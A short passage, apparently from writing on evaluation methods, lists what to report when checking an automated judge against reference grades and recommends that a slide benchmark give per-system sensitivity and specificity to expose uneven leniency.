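- how closely the grades agreed;
- whether the comparison covered all the test items or only some.

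A slide benchmark could report the same details, along with the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, because an overall agreement figure would not show whether the judge was more lenient towards one system than another.
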